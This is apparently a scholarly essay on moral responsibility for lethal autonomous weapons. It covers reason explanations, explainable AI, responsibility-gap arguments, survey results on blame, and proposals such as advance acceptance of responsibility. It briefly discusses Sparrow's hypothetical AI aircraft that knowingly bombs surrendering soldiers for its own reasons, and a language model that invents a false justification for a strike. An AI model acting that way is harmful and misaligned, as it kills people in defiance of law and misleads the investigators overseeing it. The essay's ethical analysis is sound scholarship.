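The intentional stance supports, at most, a belief about the vehicle, and no attitude at all towards the people inside. Saying that the munition "wanted" to destroy armoured vehicles and "believed" that it had found one predicts the dive. An observer who says that it hated the crew should expect it to chase them if they jumped out and ran, but it would dive on the empty vehicle, because its target profile covers vehicles and not people. Someone who says that it knew about the surrender and did not care should expect it to behave differently when a flag is visible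 to its sensors, but it behaves the same either way.

### Why the records contain no reason for ignoring the surrender

Even complete records will not show an investigator why the munition ignored the surrender. No part of its software represented surrender, so it could not have noticed the surrender and then ignored it.

The cloth may have affected the score, perhaps lowering it from 0.95 to 0.94 by covering a warm patch of the hull. It would then have been one of the causes of the output, but only as a slightly cooler patch in the image, and the software would have treated a tarpaulin the same way.

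None of the four verdicts fits the munition. It did not act from malice, because it had no attitude towards the crew. It was not reckless, because recklessness means knowingly taking a risk. It did not make the soldier's kind of honest mistake, because it correctly detected an armoured vehicle. Obedience comes closest, because the munition did what people had set it to do, but the obedient soldier, unlike the munition, understood his order and could have refused it.

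### Testing the argument from missing understanding

One can turn this into a general argument:

1. The munition has no moral understanding.
2. Anything without moral understanding cannot act for moral reasons.
3. If something does not act for moral reasons, nobody can give a reason explanation of what it does.
4. Without a reason explanation, nobody can sort a killing into malice, recklessness, honest mistake or obedience.
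5. Therefore, nobody can sort the munition's killing of the crew in this way.

Premise 1 is true of a target classifier. It would be much harder to establish for a weapon that ran on a language model.

Premise 2 is too strong. The recruit learned not to shoot at people with white flags, because they are out of the fight, and then shot a wounded driver who had no flag. He still acted for a moral reason when he spared people with flags, even though he understood that reason too poorly to apply it to her. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nothing can act on a fact it cannot register. This premise covers the munition in the example strike, but it would not cover one with a surrender detector, which might hold fire because of a surrender without understanding why surrender matters.

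Premise 3 is false as it stands, because the malicious soldier did not act for a moral reason, yet his shot is the easiest of the four to explain. A reason explanation needs reasons of some sort, but they can be terrible ones. A defender of the argument could claim that the munition had no reasons of any kind, but it is easier to suppose that it had one, namely that there was an armoured vehicle in the permitted area. All four soldiers could have said the same about their own targets. They differ in how they saw the surrender, which the munition did not register at all, so its reason would not help with the sorting.

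Premise 4 does not account for people who do wrong for no reason. Suppose a radio operator hears that a crew wants to surrender and forgets to pass the message on. He had no reason for forgetting, but we may still blame him, because he could have remembered and it was his job to. We can't blame the munition in the same way, because it could not have noticed the surrender and had no understanding of any duty to look for one. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, describes a moral agent as one that can reflect on its actions and their likely results, evaluate its reasons, and act accordingly. We can expect such an agent to do its duty and blame it if it does not. Erskine holds that current machines lack these abilities and are the tools of the people and states that use them.

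A narrower version of the argument still holds. To classify a killing by fault, we need to know either how the killer saw the morally relevant facts or that the killer could and should have noticed them. The munition had no view of these facts and could not have noticed them, so we cannot classify its action by fault. Some person may still have been at fault.

The narrower argument also does not show that using the munition is wrong. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser do object to using weapons that cannot act for the right reasons, but Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers their argument unsound. Even if Simpson is right, it is still impossible to sort the munition's action by fault. The lack of reasons even has an advantage. As Young points out, such a weapon cannot act for the wrong reasons either, so it will not kill prisoners out of revenge.

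### Could a system supply reasons?

Baum and colleagues want AI systems to give reasons for their recommendations, so that a person who acts on one can be responsible for the result. Their main example is Herbert, a manager who uses software to help him choose among job applicants. The software recommends against April because she is a Black woman, and Herbert rejects her. He knows that he is rejecting April, but without an explanation he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination. If the software had listed her postcode, hobbies and university as its main factors, he could have suspected discrimination.

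In a longer version of the story, Herbert had put April among his top three candidates and the software had not. His reasons are good but not conclusive. The software may be biased, or it may have detected something he missed, such as a pattern of similar applicants soon leaving for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so whatever he does will be arbitrary. If he knew the software's reasons, he could find out where they differ from his. The difference might be over a fact, such as how much experience April has, or over how the same facts bear on the decision.

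Baum and colleagues think reasons are better for this purpose than statements about what would have changed the result. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the software reports that it would have recommended her without the bribe. Herbert still cannot tell whether the software only gave her degree no weight or also counted the bribe against her character. He might agree with one of these judgments and not the other.

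This could be useful in a weapon that needs approval for each attack. An officer might see something white on her video feed while the software recommends attacking. If the software lists its reasons as an armoured vehicle, a score of 0.94 and a position inside the permitted area, she can see that it has not accounted for a possible surrender and that she may have information it lacks. If the list also included "white object, probably laundry", she would know to look more closely at the cloth.

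In the example strike, however, there was no such officer. Baum and colleagues accept that a self-driving car may be worth having even if nobody is directly responsible for a crash, provided it is much safer than human drivers and there is no time to hand over control with an explanation. They do not extend this to lethal autonomous weapons because they think the stakes are too high. For the munition, their proposal mainly supports putting a person back into the decision to attack, since a list of reasons produced after the strike cannot help anyone make that decision.

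It is also unclear whose reasons the software would be giving. Baum and colleagues use "reason" loosely, to mean information that plays a certain role in producing the output, and do not require the system to be aware of anything. They note that people also simplify when they explain themselves, mentioning one or two of many considerations. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons.

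Graff (2025) disagrees in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, raising objections to approaches like Davidson's and Dennett's. If reasons are internal states that cause actions, it is unclear how any state of an opaque model could count as regarding something as a point in favour of an action. If reasons come from interpreting behaviour, the explanation has to show what seemed good about the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation should also be able to answer further questions about why that seemed good, and Graff thinks nobody can do this for an opaque model.

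The example of the munition supports Graff here. If someone asks a gunner why the tank's position gave her a reason to fire, she might say that it was threatening her platoon and that she wanted them to live. If someone asks why an armoured vehicle inside the permitted area counted in favour of an attack by the munition, the answer is that people chose the target profile and the area, so after a single "why?" the questioner is already asking about people.

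The list can still be useful to the officer. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) argues that an operator who knows what supported a recommendation can decide whether those are good reasons and, if so, adopt them. Without that knowledge, the only reason the operator can give is that "the AI said so". So when the officer approves an attack, the reasons that matter are the ones she accepted, and she can answer for them. It would be safer to call the items on the software's list "factors", because "reasons" suggests that the software weighed the lives of the crew.

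Fluent explanations could be even more misleading. A company might attach a language model that turns the munition's records into sentences such as "I attacked because the vehicle threatened friendly forces," even though the records contain nothing about a threat. An inquiry that believed this explanation might treat the strike as an honest mistake, when no belief about a threat had played any part in it.

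### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli and colleagues suspect that critics of opaque AI overestimate how well people can explain themselves. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out their argument in order to reject it. According to the argument, opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, so it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.

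There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the pictures, then asked participants to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Zerilli and colleagues cite research suggesting that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as jurors, even when both do their best to be impartial.

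People often accept explanations that tell them little. In a study cited by Zerilli and colleagues, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", even though everyone using a photocopier has that reason. An inquiry could make the same mistake by accepting that the munition attacked "because the target matched the profile".

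Some of this criticism is fair. A frightened soldier may misremember what he saw, and a time-stamped record may be a better account of what a sensor registered. Zerilli and colleagues are also right that a full technical description is often the wrong request. The crew's relatives, for example, would learn little from several million model parameters.

Peters replies that people who give a reason for what they did often try to live up to it afterwards. If the soldier says "I would never shoot at a white flag. I thought it was a launcher", his comrades will expect him to look twice next time, and he will probably expect it of himself. The munition's records have no such effect on the next munition. Engineers may read them and change the software, but then the engineers are the ones responding to the reasons. Peters claims only that this tendency to live up to reasons sometimes makes people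 more transparent and trustworthy than machines. The tendency also helps more with predicting the soldier's future conduct than with finding out what happened in the ditch.

The double-standard objection is only about opacity, so it also misses a more basic problem in the example strike. When the soldier misreports his reason, there is a true answer that he has got wrong. But the munition's software would contain no view of the surrender even if it fit on one page and the investigator understood every line.

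The objection is also a weaker defence of weapons than it might seem. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard of transparency should rise with the stakes, whether a person or a machine decides, and few decisions have higher stakes than whether to kill someone. They allow a stricter standard for machines where machines could be far more accurate and less biased than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making* and defend a double standard in certain kinds of situation.

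### Asking the makers and the commander

Perhaps it was a mistake to ask for the munition's reasons if it had none. Downes (2025) summarises an argument by Elanor Taylor that asking for someone's reasons treats them as a rational being like oneself. Asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. Unlike a cloud, however, the munition had makers who designed and tested it and a commander who sent it to a particular place, and these people can explain why they did so.

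The strongest argument in *Robots and respect* that autonomous weapons disrespect the enemy's humanity works only if the robot itself does the killing. The paper grants that the argument changes if the people who order the weapon into action do the killing and the weapon is only their means. On that view, the question "why did you kill them?" is for those people to answer.

An investigator could first ask why the makers left out surrender detection, and the familiar verdicts would apply. The makers may have known that crews would surrender to the munition and not cared. They may have suspected it and skipped the tests to meet a deadline, which would be reckless. They may have honestly believed that armies would use it only against uncrewed vehicles. Or the army that ordered it may have told them to leave the detector out. The commander might likewise have known about the limitation and released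 the munition where surrenders were likely, or have relied on a manual that never mentioned it. These verdicts can apply to all of them because they are people who could take a crew's surrender into account, though how much blame each deserves is a separate question.

Some of the reasons may belong to an organisation. Erskine argues that formal organisations such as states can be moral agents, with duties and blame that do not reduce to those of any one member. A company could then owe an explanation for a design that resulted from many small choices by its staff. There might also be no reason to find. If nobody at the company ever thought about surrender, that is the true explanation, and the investigator should ask whether somebody should have thought about it.

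Even when people have reasons for their separate decisions, those reasons may not explain the combined result. Suppose the engineers left out surrender detection because they expected commanders to keep the munition away from places where crews might surrender. The commander released it in such a place because he assumed the engineers had dealt with surrender. Both can explain their own decisions, but neither had a reason for sending a munition that could not detect surrender to a place where people were likely to surrender.

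The reasons are also more general than a soldier's. An artillery shell cannot recognise surrender either, but the gunner chose where to fire it and can say why. The munition's commander chose an area and a period and can explain that choice, but he did not choose this vehicle. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) argues that people can explain their decisions even when they use opaque systems, as long as AI has the right role. It recommends against uses in which AI largely replaces human decision-making and leaves people to check its outputs. The munition entirely replaced the human choice of target, and nobody checked the target it selected.

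An honest official could therefore tell the crew's relatives how the software scored the vehicle, why the commander released the munition there, and why the makers left out surrender detection. If somebody had foreseen that crews might surrender to the munition and accepted the risk, the official could say so too. But the relatives might also ask why, once the flag was up, anyone still thought these four people should die. The official would have to say that nobody had thought about it, because by then no person was making the decision and the munition was incapable of considering the question.

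## Is anyone responsible? The responsibility gap argument

Relatives who had learned why the munition attacked would probably also want to know who was to blame. Sometimes that is easy to answer, and it hardly matters that the weapon picked its own target. An engineer who secretly set the munition to hunt ambulances, or a commander who released it over a column he knew was surrendering, would have used it to commit murder. Makers who skipped their tests to meet a deadline would have been careless.

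The responsibility gap argument is about harder cases, in which nobody misused the weapon or was careless. In a careful version of the example strike, the makers state plainly in the manual that the munition cannot detect surrender, and the army's testers confirm it. The commander reads the manual and picks an area where enemy crews have fought hard for weeks and none has surrendered. Then a crew surrenders there, and the munition kills them.

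The survey article *Responsibility Gaps* describes a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility our intuitions assign and how much the leading theories let us attribute to anyone. This differs from a failure to find the culprit, as when a company shreds its test records and investigators may never learn which person was at fault, although someone was. It also differs from bad luck, as when lightning kills a crew, because nobody is to blame and nobody thinks anyone should be.

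### Matthias on machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes on responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

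Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. We do not blame the technician, and society absorbs the cost.

Matthias then imagines a rover that learns by storing pictures of the ground it has crossed and how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the operator can point out that nobody on Earth steered it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

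In his account, programmers lose control gradually as their methods change:

- A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect it, find an error and fix it.
- A trained neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights. Its makers can test it, but they cannot read off what it has learned or what it has missed.
- A system that uses reinforcement learning may go on learning by trial and error while in use. It has to make some mistakes in order to learn, so its makers must allow them.
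- In genetic programming, software evolves other software, so no person writes the final program.
- An autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear of a fault too late to step in.

Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machines to be responsible for what they do. He thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic and that society therefore has to face a responsibility gap.

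He also rejects the reply that makers can at least predict how often a machine will fail. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that does not rule out errors, so it does not help with the question of responsibility.

This argument overlooks how much people could predict about the munition. Although no one could work out from its test results which vehicle it would hit, anyone who knew those results, and knew that it could not detect surrender, could predict almost exactly what it would do to a crew that surrendered.

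Matthias's argument is much stronger for a weapon that keeps learning after delivery. Suppose a munition updated itself after every mission and gradually began to attack tractors. Tests done before delivery would be poor evidence of how the commander's weapon now behaves. Even then, somebody decided to let it keep learning in the field. Matthias partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but he treats that as a separate issue. For weapons it is arguably the main issue, because an army can refuse to buy a munition that changes after testing.

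### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible for a robot's war crime. He imagines that an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI knows that they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them. Perhaps guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wants to frighten other soldiers, or it is avenging robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge.

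Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody whom we could fairly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers are not responsible for the deaths it causes.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible for them either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

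Sparrow accepts that careless programmers are to blame. But if the makers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. And if a weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

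The commander is a more natural candidate. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that the same reasoning may apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails if the weapon really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence what it does but do not determine it. Blaming the commander therefore becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

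The remaining candidate for responsibility is the weapon itself. Sparrow thinks that to hold someone responsible, we must at least be able to imagine punishing them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if we later found out it was innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will meet this standard. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would defeat the purpose of sparing lives.

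Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes her own decisions, so her commander does not fully control her, but she does not understand enough to be responsible for those decisions. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could still punish the commander, but Sparrow thinks that would be unfair to the commander, and that punishing nobody would be unfair to the dead.

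Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement eventually, because battles are getting faster, enemies can jam the radio link, and a weapon that has to wait for permission may lose to one that does not.

### How far the argument reaches

The munition in the example strike is very different from Sparrow's aircraft. The aircraft detects that the soldiers have surrendered and kills them anyway, and a human who did the same would be a murderer. A human gunner who could see only what the munition's sensors register would be making an honest mistake. We might blame whoever sent her to fight with such poor eyesight, but there would be no murder for which to hold anyone responsible.

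Sparrow himself would probably not find a responsibility gap in the example strike. He describes a US Air Force munition, then under development, that was meant to search 33 square miles for targets such as missile launchers and armoured vehicles and attack them by itself. It is very similar to the munition in the example. He says that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and that the problem of assigning responsibility grows as weapons become more autonomous.

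It is unclear what kind of autonomy would create a responsibility gap. The artillery example shows that unpredictability is not enough. Sparrow says the weapon must really choose, but admits that the sense in which it "could" attack the wrong target remains somewhat mysterious. Wood and Rebera, who think machines only execute processes, would deny that any weapon chooses in this sense.

The comparison with child soldiers may count against Sparrow. If a warlord gives a child a rifle and sends her into a village, most people would blame him for the people she kills there, and would blame him more because she is a child. Sparrow could reply that using child soldiers is already a terrible wrong, and that this distorts our judgement of the case. The example of a police dog avoids this difficulty. If a handler releases a dog to catch a burglar and it bites a passer-by, the handler has to answer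 for it, although the dog chose whom to bite. If the dog was well trained and the handler was careful, we may decide that nobody was to blame, and few people would see this as a new moral problem.

Much of the disagreement depends on which comparison people start with. Those who think of an autonomous weapon as a tool look for the person who used it and usually find one. Those who think of it as replacing a soldier notice that the person who would have taken the blame is gone. Philosophers who write about the gap disagree on three questions in particular:

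| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can an autonomous weapon do wrong without anyone being responsible? | Nobody controls what it chooses to attack | People control whether, where and when to use it |
| Would this be a new moral problem? | A shell does not choose its target | Soldiers' honest mistakes also leave nobody to blame |
| Can people close the gap? | Someone can agree to bear responsibility in advance, or a group can share it | They can only avoid it by not using the weapon |

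Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate partly repeats an older one about "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. Some philosophers hold that to be responsible is to be a fitting target of these attitudes. Others think that responsibility depends on some independent condition, such as having had control, and that resentment is fitting only if the person meets it. People who disagree about this may also disagree about whether the commander is responsible, even if they agree on every fact about the weapon.

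### Can a commander foresee the unpredictable?

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander can be blamed. He had control because he could choose whether to activate the weapon. He also knew that it would then act by itself, so he could foresee that it might make mistakes.

This is right as far as it goes, but it also matters what kind of mistake the commander could foresee and how likely it was. A general who sends 10,000 soldiers to war can be practically certain that some of them will commit crimes, but we do not blame the general for every crime on that basis alone. In the earlier example with 1,000 vehicles, about 2% of the munition's attacks kill people who have surrendered. A commander who knows this can foresee how these wrongful deaths will happen and how often. If he knows only that software sometimes fails, he can foresee much less, although it may be his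 job to find out more.

Some philosophers who reject the gap have tried to say exactly what a commander controls. On one definition, a commander controls whether something happens if two things are true in all relevantly similar situations:

- It would happen if the commander gave the order.
- It would not happen if the commander did not give the order.

By this definition, the commander in the example strike did not control whether these four people died. If the wind had been slightly different, the munition might have found another vehicle first. But he did control whether crews in those 24 square kilometres faced the risk of an attack that would continue even if they surrendered, because they faced it only if he released the munition.

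We often hold people responsible for risks they knowingly take, as with the driver with epilepsy who knew that a seizure might come. But people do not always deserve blame for taking a known risk. If one in 200 patients dies during a certain operation, a surgeon can foresee that some of hers will. She has to be able to explain to a widower why she operated, but if the operation was justified and she did it well, she is not to blame for his wife's death.

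The commander in the careful version of the strike may be more like the surgeon. He is answerable for releasing the munition. Whether he is also to blame depends on whether it was reasonable to take the risk, and this depends heavily on what else he could have done. If he had a remotely piloted drone available, whose pilot would have seen the flag, it is hard to justify using the munition. If enemy armour was about to overrun a field hospital and he had nothing else, it is much easier. (The crew did not consent to the risk, as the surgeon's patient did, so the commander probably needs a better justification than she does.)

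So the objection defeats the claim that commanders have no control. It does not show that somebody is to blame for every wrongful attack.

### Commanders and their soldiers

Commanders are responsible for people they do not fully control. US Army policy makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. A lieutenant cannot control every shot that his platoon fires, but he has to explain how he trained and supervised his soldiers if they kill prisoners. It would be odd if he had less to answer for after replacing his soldiers with machines.

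The comparison works well for answerability, but less well for blame. When a soldier shoots a prisoner, the soldier is guilty of murder. The lieutenant may also be at fault, for example for ignoring earlier warnings, but he is usually not guilty of the murder unless he ordered or encouraged it. If a machine like Sparrow's aircraft takes the soldier's place, the lieutenant can still be at fault for poor supervision, but nobody is guilty of deliberately killing the prisoner. It would be unfair to blame the lieutenant for deliberate killing as well just because there is no one else to blame.

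This is perhaps the best case for a responsibility gap, but it requires a machine that deliberately kills people it knows have surrendered. The munition in the example strike could not do that.

Another way to resist Sparrow's conclusion is to argue that machines can be punished. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes this approach, disputing the part of his argument that it calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. This would not help in the case of the munition, which destroyed itself in the attack and had nothing resembling an interest in avoiding its destruction.

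### Does a just war require someone to blame?

Sparrow gives several reasons to think somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He thinks we owe this to our enemies as a minimal form of respect, and without it we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. Rules such as distinction presuppose that we can say whose attack it was. Without identifiable culprits, nobody could prosecute war crimes, and armies would probably fight more brutally.

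Most of these reasons support something weaker than Sparrow needs. If an officer comes forward, says he ordered the attack and explains why, he gives the relatives much of what Sparrow thinks they are entitled to, even if he is not to blame. The officer also treats the dead as people whose deaths require a justification. But Sparrow rules out the commander and the machine by asking whether it would be fair to punish them. Somebody can be answerable without deserving punishment, so the argument leaves open that someone could give the enemy the respect Sparrow describes.

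His point about prosecution is different, because a court needs a guilty person, not just someone willing to explain. If armies could avoid war crimes charges by giving the worst jobs to machines, they would have a reason to do so. This worry is serious, but it is about incentives, and governments might be able to deal with it by changing the law.

The first premise also depends on how often a weapon leaves nobody responsible. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is responsible for a death, but he objects to weapons for which this is typical. If only 2% of the munition's attacks kill people who have surrendered, the commander can readily accept responsibility for the rest, because he sent it to attack crews that were still fighting. Even if nobody were responsible for the 2%, such attacks would not be typical of the weapon.

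Gaps may therefore be rare. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) lists Königs among the philosophers who doubt that there are any. Many apparent gaps disappear once an investigator asks who tested the weapon, who bought it and who chose the area, because somebody often turns out to have been careless. Others may be harmless, in that nobody was to blame. Nobody is to blame for a soldier's honest and reasonable mistake either, and armies have not treated that as a reason to stop using soldiers.

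Some philosophers compare such deaths to the collapse of a bridge. Engineers might design a bridge to withstand any storm likely within a century. If it collapses in an ordinary storm, somebody has probably made a mistake, but perhaps nobody has if the storm was far worse than the bridge was designed for, because society decided that a stronger bridge would cost too much. Similarly, a government could decide how reliable an autonomous weapon must be and treat any remaining wrongful deaths as accidents.

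The two cases differ, though. People who use a bridge share in the savings and can have some say in how strong it should be, while an enemy crew gains nothing from the munition and has no say in how many surrendering crews it may kill. The munition's failure is also regular, unlike a freak storm, and it would be odd to call a failure predicted in the manual an accident.

### Nobody responsible, or too many people?

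Some philosophers think the real difficulty is that many people are responsible for the harm AI systems cause. In the example strike, an engineer left out surrender detection, a manager approved the design, an official bought the munition, a lawyer reviewed it and a commander released it. The involvement of the others doesn't make any of them less responsible, just as five people who push a car off a cliff together are not each only a fifth to blame.

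This is convincing if "responsible" means answerable, since the relatives could fairly ask all five for their reasons. It is less convincing if "responsible" means blameworthy. If all five took proper care, as in the careful version, their number doesn't make any of them guilty, so they could all owe an explanation without anyone deserving blame.

When several people are responsible, it can also look to outsiders as if there is a responsibility gap. If each of the five refers the relatives to someone else, the relatives may conclude that nobody was responsible, even though all five were.

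### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps, which Kneer and Christen summarise. The table applies them to the example strike.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the example strike |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who fairly deserves blame or legal liability | Everyone took proper care, and the crew still died |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can understand and explain what happened | The commander cannot say why the software scored the vehicle at 0.94 |
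| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The defence ministry keeps the test results secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and motivated to fulfil them | No engineer thinks it is their job to ask about surrender |

Closing one of these gaps can leave another open. A court might convict the commander of recklessness, which would close the culpability gap. But if nobody can explain how the software works, the relatives still won't know why it picked this vehicle. If the ministry instead publishes every record, citizens will have their explanation, but it may show that nobody was to blame.

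Unlike most responsibility gaps, the active responsibility gap can exist before anyone has died. It is probably the most useful one to consider when evaluating a weapon before use, because the evaluator can still assign an engineer to ask about surrender.

### The retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher has added a psychological problem. As Kneer and Christen describe his position, he argues that a machine may cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. He also claims that people are retributivists, meaning that when someone or something causes harm, they want to hold somebody responsible and punish them. A "retribution gap" arises when people want a culprit and there isn't one.

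Danaher fears that this gap would lead people to look for scapegoats, such as a commander who had taken every precaution. Companies might exploit the desire for a culprit by encouraging people to blame the robot. If courts repeatedly refused to punish anyone, people might lose trust in the law. Danaher, who thinks retribution is appropriate, also worries that its opponents would use such cases to argue against it.

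Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the desire for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks we should take responsibility for these feelings and ask what to do about them. He seems right about justice, but his reply does not remove Danaher's practical worry, because a grieving family may still want someone to go to prison even if nobody deserves it.

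### Whom people blame

Kneer and Christen tested how people respond to a case like Sparrow's. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey language.

Each participant read one of two stories in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but the pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. In one story the pilot is Woods, an experienced human, and in the other it is EMEX2, an AI system that is "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how far the pilot and the general were each causally and morally responsible for the deaths. The researchers asked about causal responsibility separately so that people would not confuse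 it with moral responsibility.

People judged the bombing about equally wrong in both stories, but they assigned moral responsibility differently. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
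| How much more responsible the general was when the pilot was an AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants held EMEX2 less responsible than Woods. Still, they did not treat the idea of a responsible machine as absurd, though Sparrow had expected people to baulk at blaming one. EMEX2's average responsibility rating was significantly above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan.

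When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the two stories in any country. People seem to have moved some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general, instead of concluding that there was less of it. This fits Danaher's prediction that people will look for a culprit even when the pilot is a machine. But participants rated responsibility, not punishment, so their answers are only indirect evidence of a desire for retribution.

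Kneer and Christen also write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system. Their results do not straightforwardly show this, because participants held the general *more* responsible when the pilot was an AI, but still less responsible than the human pilot in the other story. So an army that replaces Woods with EMEX2 loses the person people would have blamed most, and the general takes on only part of that blame.

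The survey cannot show whether the general deserved any blame, because the participants may have been wrong, as nearly all philosophers would say they were about EMEX2. They also read only one story, and its description of an AI that makes its own decisions may have encouraged them to blame the AI. A story about a munition that matches heat signatures to a target profile might have produced different answers. All three countries are rich democracies, so people elsewhere might answer differently.

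Even so, the results suggest that "the machine decided" could work as an excuse. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this the most pressing ethical risk of military AI. He worries less that machines will become moral agents than that commanders will use them as a pretext to give up responsibility for their own judgement. Fear of falling behind a faster enemy makes this more tempting, because hesitation starts to look dangerous. If a commander releases the munition without reading the manual and afterwards says that nobody could have known what it would do, there is no responsibility gap, because he could have known and it was his job to find out.

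## Assigning moral responsibility to makers, commanders and states

Before using an autonomous weapon, a commander who has read the manual still needs to know what he will be responsible for. So do the engineers who designed it and the government that bought it. Several philosophers have proposed ways to assign this responsibility, mostly in reply to Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.

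### Signing a "blank check"

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's reasons for not blaming the programmers, the robot or the commander after a strike. But they think it would be fair to blame a senior person who had accepted the blame beforehand. They call this "blank check" responsibility, and it would work roughly like this:

1. A state makes accepting responsibility a condition of holding the office that decides whether to use the weapons, such as president or general.
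2. The office-holder learns that the weapons make their own decisions and may act wrongly.
3. She decides freely whether to deploy them. If somebody forces her to agree, that person is responsible instead.
4. If she deploys them, she publicly accepts the blame, and the praise, for whatever they do.
5. If a weapon commits a crime, she faces punishment, such as losing her office or going to prison.

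Champagne and Tonkens propose that an army use autonomous weapons only if someone has signed to accept blame for what the weapons do. They compare the signatory to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' actions even when nothing she did led to them. They also expect the proposal to make leaders careful, since a president who could go to prison for a robot's crime has a good reason to find out how the robot behaves.

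The main objection is that agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. If a mother offers to go to prison for a robbery her son committed, and a court accepts, the court is punishing an innocent woman. Champagne and Tonkens reply that responsibility does not always need a causal link between the person and the act, and that consent removes what is unfair about scapegoating. Consent may remove the unfairness to the signatory, but it cannot make her a wrongdoer. The proposal works better for answerability, because people can take on a duty to explain and make amends just by agreeing to it, as a guarantor takes on somebody else's debt.

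Responsibility accepted in advance for the munition in the example strike would not be open-ended, because its attacks on surrendering crews are predictable. Champagne and Tonkens say their proposal is for far more independent machines, because people can already be responsible for existing weapons through programming or activating them. A state could still ask a general to accept responsibility for the munition. But if the makers had kept quiet about its attacks on surrendering crews, she would not have known what she was agreeing to, and her consent would count for much less.

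### The moral gambit

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard would ask more people to accept responsibility in advance. Chomanski (2023) describes and criticises their proposal in *A Moral Bind*. Designers, developers and users know that they cannot predict everything an autonomous weapon will do. If they go ahead anyway, they take a "moral gambit", accepting responsibility for unforeseen harm as well as intended effects. Each person accepts this responsibility voluntarily and as an individual, so an army cannot simply assign it to a rank.

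Taddeo and Blanchard add several conditions. People must be able to interpret how the system works and assess how predictable it is. Those who decide to use it must understand it well, weigh the risks against the benefits and use it only where necessary. The army also needs a way to find mistakes and make amends. Auditors should check the weapon and how the army acquires and uses it.

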